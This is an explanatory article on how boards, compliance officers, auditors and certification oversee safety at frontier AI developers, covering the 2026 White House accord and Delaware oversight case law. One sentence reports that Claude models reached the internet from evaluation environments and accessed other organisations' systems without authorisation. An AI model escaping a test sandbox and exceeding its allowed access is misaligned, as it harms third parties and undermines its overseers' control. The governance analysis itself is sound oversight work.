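# Board oversight, compliance officers and safety certification at AI developers

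## The parts of a safety compliance system at an AI developer

A safety compliance system is the people, procedures and records a company uses to check that it follows its own safety rules. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, those rules specify which dangerous abilities staff must test for before a release, what protections a model needs if it has them, and who may grant an exception. Engineers and researchers do nearly all of this work, but a small board of directors is responsible for overseeing the company. Directors meet a handful of times a year and often hold other jobs, and most have never trained a model, so they need a way to find out whether staff followed the procedures.

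Directors depend on reports written mostly by the managers they oversee. A manager under pressure to launch a product has reasons to describe test results favorably, and a manager acting in good faith may not know that somebody skipped a test. The research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* lists as an open problem how committees can challenge a developer's policies in a way that is "informed, independent and actionable". It is hard to be both informed and independent because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it.

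### Who does what in the company

Shareholders own the company and usually elect its directors, who together form the board. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a body of trustees can also elect and replace directors. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, a paper on advisory bodies for AI companies, describes a board that sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires the other executives and directs the staff through them. Management makes the decisions that the board has not reserved for itself, often including whether to release a model.

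Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. Most large companies have an audit committee, which follows the financial accounts more closely than the full board can. A safety committee does the same for safety. These committees usually consist wholly or mainly of independent directors, meaning directors without ties to management or the company that would bias their judgment. The exact test for independence depends on the applicable rule.

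Most of the rules are in a frontier AI framework, a published document that sets out how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework sets thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, describes how staff will test for it, and lists the protections required if a model has it. The developer writes the framework and can revise it, but directors can still use it to judge the company's conduct.

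Suppose a framework requires staff to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and, if a model scores above a set level, to install a filter that blocks requests for such help. The testing team might test an early version of a model that other engineers then train further. Engineers might install the filter but exempt a few large customers. An executive might waive the test to meet a launch date. In each case, the board could receive the same one-line report that the model went through the framework's process before release.

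### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, use the three lines model to organise their internal checks. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, popularised it as "three lines of defense" and issued a revised version in 2020. The model groups staff by how closely their work involves the risk.

The first line consists of the units that own a risk, which at an AI developer are the teams that train, test and release models. They have the primary duty to keep the risk down because only they can change what causes it. The second line is a compliance function, often alongside risk management and security staff. It turns the framework into specific requirements, monitors whether the model teams meet them and objects when they do not, but it answers to management. Internal audit, the third line, is separate from the teams it checks. It tests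 whether the controls work, including the compliance function's monitoring, and reports to the board.

In the invented example, the testing team runs the biological weapons test. Compliance staff keep a list of required tests and refuse to close the release file until they have seen a result for the exact version being released. Some months later, internal auditors pick a few past releases and trace each from the file back to the original test logs. They would probably discover that the test was run on an outdated version, and would also find out whether compliance staff had checked for this.

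Reviewers further from the model teams are more independent but know less about the tests. The model teams understand their tests best and have the most reason to excuse a gap in them, whereas an internal auditor with a background in finance may not recognise a poor test. Each group may also check less carefully because it assumes that another has already checked. A company cannot save the cost of an audit team by treating the board as its third line. In the three lines model, directors sit above all three groups and receive their findings. Without internal auditors, a board hears only from people who answer to the chief executive.

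### Evaluating a model, auditing a procedure, certifying a fact

Writers on AI safety often use these terms interchangeably, although a director learns something different from each.

In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and record how well it performs or how it behaves. The results apply to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

An audit examines a company's conduct against a stated criterion, such as a clause of its safety framework. The auditor uses records, interviews and repeat tests to establish whether the company met the criterion. Financial auditors also distinguish between a control's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people did follow it over a given period. For example, a filter might pass on design but fail on operation if the company exempted large customers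 from it.

A certification is a signed statement by a named person or body that something is true, for instance that staff completed every required test on the version the company released. Signing produces no new knowledge about the model, but if there is a penalty for signing a false statement, the signer has a reason to ask questions first. An outside body normally bases its certificate on an audit against a published standard.

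A model can score as safe on an evaluation even if the company's staff ignored half of their procedures. Staff can also follow a procedure exactly and pass an audit while the model is still dangerous, because the procedure tests for the wrong thing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. At least part of the fault in these recent incidents lay in the testing arrangements, which could not be seen from a test score. An auditor could have asked who had confirmed that the environment had no route to the internet.

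For now, developers do most of this checking themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes companies that run their own evaluations and publish their own safety assessments.

### The accord of September 2026

The most prominent recent attempt to combine these parts is the accord that President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper that printed long extracts, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’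 accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives of AMD and Palantir among the attendees who did not sign.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it.

The single page of commitments calls for four layers:

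1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in training and in use. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also stop models from breaking into technical systems.
2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone repairs any faults.
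3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

Most of this matches the three lines model, with an outside auditor added and the directors on top. The exception is the internal team, which has both the compliance function's job of getting faults repaired and internal audit's job of judging whether the controls work. A team that does both will soon be judging its own repairs. The text allows a company to split the work between two teams but doesn't require it. The four layers also don't include a senior compliance officer or a certification that anyone must sign.

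The signatories also left most of the working details open. According to an analysis in The National Law Review, the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, which methods to use, what to report or whether to publish the results. Each company hires and pays its own auditor. The accord doesn't specify how the board committee should work or how it should respond when an auditor finds a serious problem, and it has no test for the independence of the directors on the committee.

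Two phrases in the accord make these gaps wider than they look. One is "auditor or evaluator". The accord defines neither word, so a company could arguably comply by hiring a firm that measures its model's hacking skills and never opens the release files. The other is "operating as intended", which refers to the company's own intentions, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed. A shared minimum standard would help, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. It also notes that the accord purports to cover companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Far more companies deploy such models than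 train them, so it is unclear how far the text reaches beyond its six signatories.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that negotiates security conditions on foreign investments, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and that the firmer word "will" covers only the promise to keep meeting. The former official argues that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from an investment agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The criticism is fair for the main clause but slightly understates the document, because the closing passage printed by The Tribune adds that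 "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

Some commentators defend the accord's loose drafting. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that letting a company choose an auditor without a government licence avoids the usual problems of official licensing, while still giving outsiders a chance to find flaws in a process before anyone is harmed. It adds that audited procedures would later help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. The National Law Review's analysis is more guarded, but suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful for longer than a rule on how to build a model. Both arguments depend on auditors having enough access and being free to report what they find, and the accord leaves both conditions to the companies.

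### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House now lists SpaceX where the September document listed xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the resulting commitments, which correspond to the four layers as follows.

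| Date | Commitment | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside check |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene the independent board committee to check compliance with the accord (an aim only) | Board committee |

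The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The White House statement, which CNA quotes from a Reuters report, also changes the auditor's task. In September the outside reviewer was to assess whether the company's controls work. In December the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds closer to evaluation than to audit. The change may just be loose wording, but a company that would rather have outsiders test its models than its procedures could now cite either text.

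Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. The standards are "internal", so the six companies may end up with six different sets. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, the day the standards are due. Directors who meet by then can confirm that the company has formed a team, hired an auditor and adopted standards. But they will have almost no record of how the controls perform under those standards, and they may not yet have an auditor's report.

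## What the law expects of directors

The accord has no legal force, but the directors of the companies that signed it owed those companies legal duties long before September 2026. If directors breach those duties, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. A court can then order the directors to repay the company's losses out of their own money, though courts almost never do.

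In the United States, these duties come from the law of the state where a company incorporates, wherever it has its offices. Most large companies choose Delaware, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals.

### Care, loyalty and good faith

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before making a decision, and they breach it only through gross negligence. A director who approves a sale without reading the valuation may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own, so a director who buys the company's land at half its value breaches it.

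Judges rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. A board that expected judges to punish every bad outcome would avoid risks that shareholders want it to take.

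Delaware also lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Under such a clause, a director who skimmed the test results and then approved a dangerous model would probably pay nothing. Justice Randy Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, explains that the clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. To win damages, shareholders therefore have to show disloyalty, which usually means showing bad faith if the directors made no improper profit. Holland quotes three examples of bad faith from an earlier case: a director acts for some purpose other than the company's interests, intends to break the law, or knows of a duty to act and deliberately does nothing. The duty of oversight grew out of the third example.

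### How the duty of oversight developed

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. Chancellor William Allen (1996) read that ruling narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health care company with about 7,000 employees, paid consulting fees and research grants to doctors, some of whom prescribed its products to patients on government insurance. Federal law forbids payments for referrals, and the company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, which shareholders tried to recover from the directors.

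Allen thought the directors would very probably have won. Lawyers regularly reviewed the company's guide to contracts with doctors, the company had an internal audit plan and an ethics hotline, and its outside auditor had reported no material weaknesses in its controls. Under the settlement the directors paid nothing and the board set up a compliance committee. Allen nevertheless used the case to state that a board must make sure, in good faith, that a reporting system exists to bring it the right information in time. He also called this kind of claim, still known as a Caremark claim, "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

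Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and defined two ways to breach the duty:

1. The directors "utterly failed" to put in place any system of reporting or controls.
2. The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so did not learn of problems that needed their attention. Most suits of this kind concern warnings, or "red flags", that reached the board and that the board ignored.

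To hold directors liable for failed oversight, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Stone v. Ritter, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2006, concerned AmSouth, a bank whose staff had failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running a fraud through its accounts. The bank paid $50 million, and a federal agency found that its programme against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won because they had set up a system for reporting such problems to the board, even though the warnings never reached them. The consultancy KPMG had described a compliance department of nineteen people, a compliance officer who briefed the board every year and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. Justice Holland refused to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

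Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed the limits of that tolerance. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, inspectors had found hygiene failures at its plants since 2009, and ten listeria tests came back positive in 2014 alone. The board's minutes for that year contain a single remark about sanitation, that an outside audit "went well". The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it.

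The lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, paid an outside auditor and met its regulators' requirements for monitoring. Strine replied that these were management's controls and did not show that the board had tried to keep itself informed about food safety, which was "essential and mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream. Directors have wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system, so he did not ask whether a better one would have caught the listeria. But they must make a good faith effort to have one.

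The Boeing ruling applied the same reasoning to a much larger company. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on one faulty sensor pushed their noses down. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, held that shareholders could pursue both kinds of oversight claim. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the chief executive updated the board when he chose to, mainly on production and the company's image. The board argued that it had followed the regulator's certification of the aircraft, work that Boeing's own engineers partly performed for the regulator, but Zurn answered that the directors had done so to track the production schedule. The board's first call after the first crash was optional, and in February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors formally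 resolved to delay any investigation.

Zurn also had unusually direct evidence of what the directors knew. Days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed a proposal to spend a whole board meeting on quality. He recalled that every board meeting at another company where he and a fellow director had served opened with product safety, before finance. In Zurn's view, such emails showed that directors had known what a proper system would look like.

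Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge must accept the facts that shareholders allege, and neither judge found that the directors had acted in bad faith. But this stage often decides the case. A derivative suit takes the decision to sue away from the board, so shareholders must first show that at least half the directors could not make that decision impartially. They can do so by showing that the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves, or in some cases by showing personal ties. At Blue Bell, the result depended on a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

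Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2023) of the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to executives in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. He allowed a claim against the company's head of human resources, who had harassed staff himself and whom shareholders accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. An officer must try to get the information needed for the job, and must either deal with warnings or report them to the chief executive and the board. The duty generally covers only the officer's own area, although a particularly serious warning from outside it may also require the officer to speak up. Shareholders must still prove bad faith. At an AI developer, the duty would most obviously apply to the executive in charge of safety testing.

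### What the Boeing and Meta directors paid

The Boeing directors settled two months after Zurn's ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) reports that the directors' and executives' insurers paid the full amount to the company, not to the shareholders who sued. The crashes had killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered a little over 1% of the loss. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation or safety experience. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* reports that it promised an ombudsperson to handle complaints from the engineers who do the regulator's work inside the company.

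Meta's shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop repeated breaches of Facebook users' privacy, and of overpaying in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Insurance Journal (2025) puts their demand at no less than $7 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was the first on a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). After one day, the parties settled for $190 million, less than 3% of the demand, and the court has since approved the settlement. Insurers are again paying. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* adds that Meta must strengthen its privacy oversight and its protections for whistleblowers.

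Judging by these two cases, an oversight suit can lead to years of litigation and the publication of private emails, but directors probably won't have to pay anything themselves.

### When directors may rely on reports

Few directors can check a biological weapons evaluation themselves, and the law does not expect them to. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" (quoted in Uebler, 2010) on the company's records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) says that directors relying on an expert must do so in good faith and believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, and that the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

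Each condition could cause trouble at a frontier developer. A firm that measures a model's hacking skills may not be competent to judge whether staff followed the release procedure, so a clean report from it protects directors only on the model's hacking skills. A company that hires the first available auditor to meet the 31 December deadline may struggle to show that it chose with reasonable care. Directors can hardly rely in good faith on a report that they have reason to doubt. Boeing's chief executive repeatedly told the board that the 737 MAX was safe, even after the press had blamed its software for the first crash. Zurn treated the directors' acceptance of those assurances as evidence against them, although she was applying the duty of oversight, not section 141(e).

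### Three developers

Three hypothetical Delaware companies each have a framework that includes the biological weapons test and filter from the earlier example. Each releases a model that somebody then uses in an attack. The companies lose billions in damages and cancelled contracts, and their shareholders sue the directors.

**Developer A** has a capable testing team, and its chief executive often tells the board that safety comes first. But no committee is responsible for safety, the board never sets aside time for it, and managers don't have to report test results upward. These facts are close to those in Blue Bell and Boeing, and a judge would probably let the suit go ahead on the first kind of breach. The directors could point to the published framework and a good review by outside evaluators, but Blue Bell's directors made the same argument about their manual and audits, and lost. At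 trial, the shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting a duty.

**Developer B** has a safety committee that meets every quarter, which defeats a claim that it had no oversight system. In March, internal auditors tell the committee that engineers have exempted several large customers from the filter. In May, a researcher reports that the team tested an outdated version of the model. The committee defers both items until after the launch and never returns to them. The nearest parallel is Boeing's resolution to delay its investigation, and the shareholders would have a good claim that the directors ignored warnings. Even a weak response would have protected the directors better than none. The McDonald's directors escaped liability in March 2023 because they had responded to warnings about harassment with steps such as new training and outside advisers,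 even though the harassment had continued.

**Developer C**'s committee receives the same two warnings. It questions the testers, asks an outside specialist how much the changes made since testing matter, and reads an estimate of what a delay would cost. The specialist thinks the risk is small. The committee votes to release the model and records its reasons. The business judgment rule protects the directors, and section 141(e) protects their reliance on the specialist. Even if they had asked too few questions, the exculpation clause would probably spare them damages. They would lose these protections if, for instance, they had a personal stake in the launch or knew that the release was illegal.

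Developer C's directors may have accepted more danger to the public than Developer A's, whose testing team might have done everything right. But Developer C's directors are the least likely of the three boards to be held liable, because the duty of oversight concerns whether directors set up a reporting system and responded to what it reported. The duty does not limit the risk a company may impose on other people.

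The hypothetical assumes that a judge would treat AI safety as mission critical. That is easy to argue for a company that does little except train AI models, and harder for Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Boeing had other lines of business too, but commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017.

It also matters whether the company broke a law or only its own framework. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation. Strine mentions a failed suit against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars lost on subprime mortgages. Those losses came from ordinary business risk, and a developer's directors could describe a lapse from a voluntary framework as business risk too. According to Mondaq, AI regulation also gives directors no minimum standard for judging whether they have done enough.

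Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to publish what they have done to fulfil their frameworks. Large developers must also pass on whistleblowers' reports to their officers and directors every quarter. Their boards will therefore receive warnings even if they never asked for any, and directors will find it harder to claim that they did not know.

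### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code, in *Duties of directors* (2024), requires the board of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for safety decisions, under which its directors may consider only its mission.

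The first ruling on how the duty to balance applies to a sale of the company came on 29 July 2026. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price for shareholders. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook declined to apply that standard to a public benefit corporation because it conflicts with the duty to balance. The same reasoning should help directors who delay a profitable model for the public's sake, since shareholders could not object merely that the delay cost them money.

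The balancing duty does much less to force a reluctant board to act. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the public benefit, so people harmed by a model cannot use the provision to sue. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed, they have no personal stake in it, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted developer worth $500 billion, 2% is a $10 billion stake. Very few investors hold that much, and those who do seldom want to sue over too little caution.

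The balancing provision does not change the ordinary duty of oversight, so Developer A's directors could not use the company's public purpose to excuse the lack of a reporting system. For Developer C's directors, the duty to balance mainly means recording one more factor in the minutes.

### Is the duty of oversight enough?

There is still a case for a separate rule on AI safety committees, even though directors must already set up a reporting system and respond to the problems it reveals, because that duty exists to protect the company. Zurn acknowledged at the start of her ruling that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but said that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", the company and its shareholders. If a developer's model injured thousands of people but the developer never had to pay for it, the company would have little or no loss to recover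 from its directors. The interests of the company and the public are closer when an accident is expensive for the company, but they diverge again in the gravest cases, where the harm could exceed anything that a company or its insurers can pay.

Because oversight liability requires proof of bad faith, it doesn't cover the most common kind of failure, a compliance system that exists but doesn't work. AmSouth's directors won their case even though the company's extensive compliance programme had failed. An AI developer's board could similarly satisfy the duty by holding quarterly safety meetings and receiving pages of test results, even if the tests measured the wrong thing.

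Shareholder suits also come late, because in practice shareholders need a large loss before they have anything to claim. Boeing's shareholders first sued eight months after the second 737 MAX crash. The Court of Chancery can order changes in governance only for the future, and such changes do not always prevent another safety failure. In January 2024, about two years after a judge approved Boeing's settlement and its safety reforms, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

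Defenders of the duty reply that it works mainly through the advice lawyers give to boards. After *Marchand*, Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) told boards to document their discussions of legal compliance and their responses to problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) repeated the point for product safety, and stressed that the documents should be in a form the company can give to shareholders. Zurn gave boards a strong reason to follow this advice when she inferred that anything helpful to the directors did not exist if it was not among the more than 44,100 documents Boeing had produced.

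This may well affect how boards behave. A director who expects a judge to read the minutes has a reason to ask which version of a model the staff tested, and the manager has to commit to an answer in writing. But the advice is evidence of what lawyers recommend, and only weak evidence of whether companies become safer. A board can also keep excellent minutes for a future judge without changing any of its decisions. The duty is most useful against a board like Developer A's, which has no reporting system and is also the easiest kind to correct.

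### Changes in Delaware, Texas and Nevada

The argument from record-keeping depends on shareholders being able to see the records. Delaware gives them a right to inspect a company's books before they sue, and this right supplied the facts that the Boeing suit needed, according to K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022). In March 2025, a Delaware law known as SB 21 narrowed the right. Shareholders can now usually get only formal records, such as minutes and board papers, unless they show a compelling need for more. Messages like Arthur Collins's email would be much harder to obtain today. Boards still have a reason to keep minutes, because without them they lose part of this protection, and a court can order the company to hand over whatever serves the same purpose.

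SB 21 also created safe harbours for deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. In such deals, the law presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules and the director is not a party to the deal. This presumption would make it harder to challenge a director's independence using the facts Strine examined, such as who had helped the director's career and whose name was on a college building. The provision does not directly govern oversight suits, though defence lawyers may cite it in them. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the safe harbours on 27 February 2026. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes SB 21 as an effort to win back companies that were considering a move to another state.

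Texas and Nevada compete for those companies with rules that protect directors more. SpaceX, now a signatory of the accord, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Under a Texas law of May 2025, shareholders who sue directors of a listed company must show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of the law. The law also lets a listed company require a stake of up to 3% to bring a derivative suit, and it generally denies shareholders access to emails and text messages. Nevada protects directors even without a charter clause, unless their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

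For oversight claims, Texas law differs less from Delaware law than it appears to, because Delaware also requires proof that directors knew they were failing in their duties. The Texas limit on who may sue probably matters more. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 3% threshold would exclude every shareholder or group with less than $30 billion of stock, including nearly all the pension funds that usually bring these cases. The two funds that led the Boeing suit together held about 1.2 million shares, roughly 0.2% of the company.

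## The compliance procedures a board can adopt

Delaware judges leave the design of a reporting system to the directors, so each board has to write its own rules or borrow someone else's. The board usually adopts a short policy, and management writes detailed instructions for carrying it out. Directors can check whether staff followed the policy only if its requirements are more specific than "take safety seriously."

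### One release decision from start to finish

Suppose a developer's board has adopted a policy on biological weapons, and the company wants to release a new model. Under the policy, testers give a planning task to two groups of people with no training in biology, one using the model and the other only a search engine. If the group with the model completes at least 20% more of the steps, the company may not release the model without a filter that blocks requests for such help. The board agreed on this threshold months earlier, before there was a launch date that could influence its decision.

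The testers run the evaluation on the exact version due for release, and the group with the model does 27% better. Within two days they send a report to the head of research, who decides on releases under the policy, and to the compliance officer. The report gives the result, the version number, the methods the testers used to draw out the model's abilities, and anything they had no time to test. Because the compliance officer gets a copy directly, the head of research can't soften the result before the officer sees it.

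The head of research approves the release with the filter and signs the decision alone. If a group of ten had decided, each member could later say that the others seemed confident.

Then the sales team asks to exempt three drug companies, whose scientists complain that the filter blocks legitimate work. The policy allows exceptions because staff might otherwise make them without recording them. Sales has to record the reason, the customers, an end date 30 days away and a substitute protection, in this case a daily review of what the three companies ask the model. The head of research signs the exception. The compliance officer objects in writing that nobody has been assigned to do the reviews.

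Any exception to a required protection must reach the chair of the board safety committee within a day, along with any objection from the compliance officer. Managers do not decide whether an exception is important enough to report. The chair asks who will do the reviews and lets the exception stand once someone is named.

After 30 days, a compliance check finds that one customer still has unfiltered access because the engineer who was supposed to end it has changed teams. Staff restore the filter, read what the customer asked in the meantime, and change the system so that exemptions expire automatically. The committee keeps the item on its agenda until someone has tested the change.

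### What the board decides and what it leaves to management

The directors in this example decided how much risk to accept, who could release a model, and which events they had to hear about and how soon. Managers designed the test, built the filter and decided whether to release the model. With some expert advice, a director can judge whether 20% is a sensible limit, but few directors could judge whether the filter works.

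Real developers divide the work differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. At OpenAI, leadership decides and accepts any remaining risk, but a board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the paper examined, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the board approved the policy and received the reports.

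Naver's directors are clearly responsible for each release, but a part-time board working from one report will probably approve what management recommends. OpenAI's arrangement takes less of the directors' time. But the power to reverse a decision is much less useful after a launch, when people may already have misused the model, so the committee needs to hear about difficult cases beforehand.

### Rules a board can borrow

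The oldest template comes from American criminal law. Federal judges use the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) when they sentence a convicted company, and may set a lower fine if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme. At a minimum, the company must do seven things:

1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. Give the programme proper oversight. The board must understand it, a senior executive must have overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it day to day must have enough resources and authority, and direct access to the board or a board committee.
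3. Make reasonable efforts to keep people with a known history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. Train directors, executives and staff.
5. Monitor and audit compliance, evaluate the programme periodically, and let staff report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. Reward compliance and discipline people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to stop them.
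7. Respond to any crime it detects, and change the programme to prevent a similar one.

The company must also periodically reassess which crimes are most likely in its business. A single offence doesn't prove that the programme was ineffective, but repeated similar misconduct counts against it.

A board can easily adapt the list to AI safety by replacing "crime" with "breach of the framework". But a company can release a dangerous model without committing a crime, so the prospect of a lower criminal fine gives it little reason to build a better filter.

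The European Union's template deals more directly with AI developers, who can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), divides the management of severe risks into four duties. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) A large company counts as having met this part of the code if it assigns the duties as follows.

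| Duty | Who holds it | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board safety committee |
| Ownership: managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The compliance officer |
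| Assurance: telling the board whether the controls are adequate | The head of internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | Nobody so far |

The last row shows a gap in the invented policy. Compliance staff found the forgotten exemption, but nobody separate from them checked whether they had missed others. The accord's single internal team could leave the same gap, because it may perform both of the last two duties.

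Directors must also oversee whether the people with these duties have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers who have to compete with product teams for computing power may test less. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a less formal part of the code says developers should foster a healthy risk culture, for instance by allowing internal challenges to risk decisions. A board that wants a full text to start from can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the EU code.

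California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), available in full as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure that staff carry it out. The law doesn't specify those practices, so a company could probably comply by describing a steering group that no director attends.

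The rules on staff reports are much more precise. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously, and must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must also report to officers and directors every quarter on the complaints and its responses, although an officer or director accused in a complaint need not receive that complaint.

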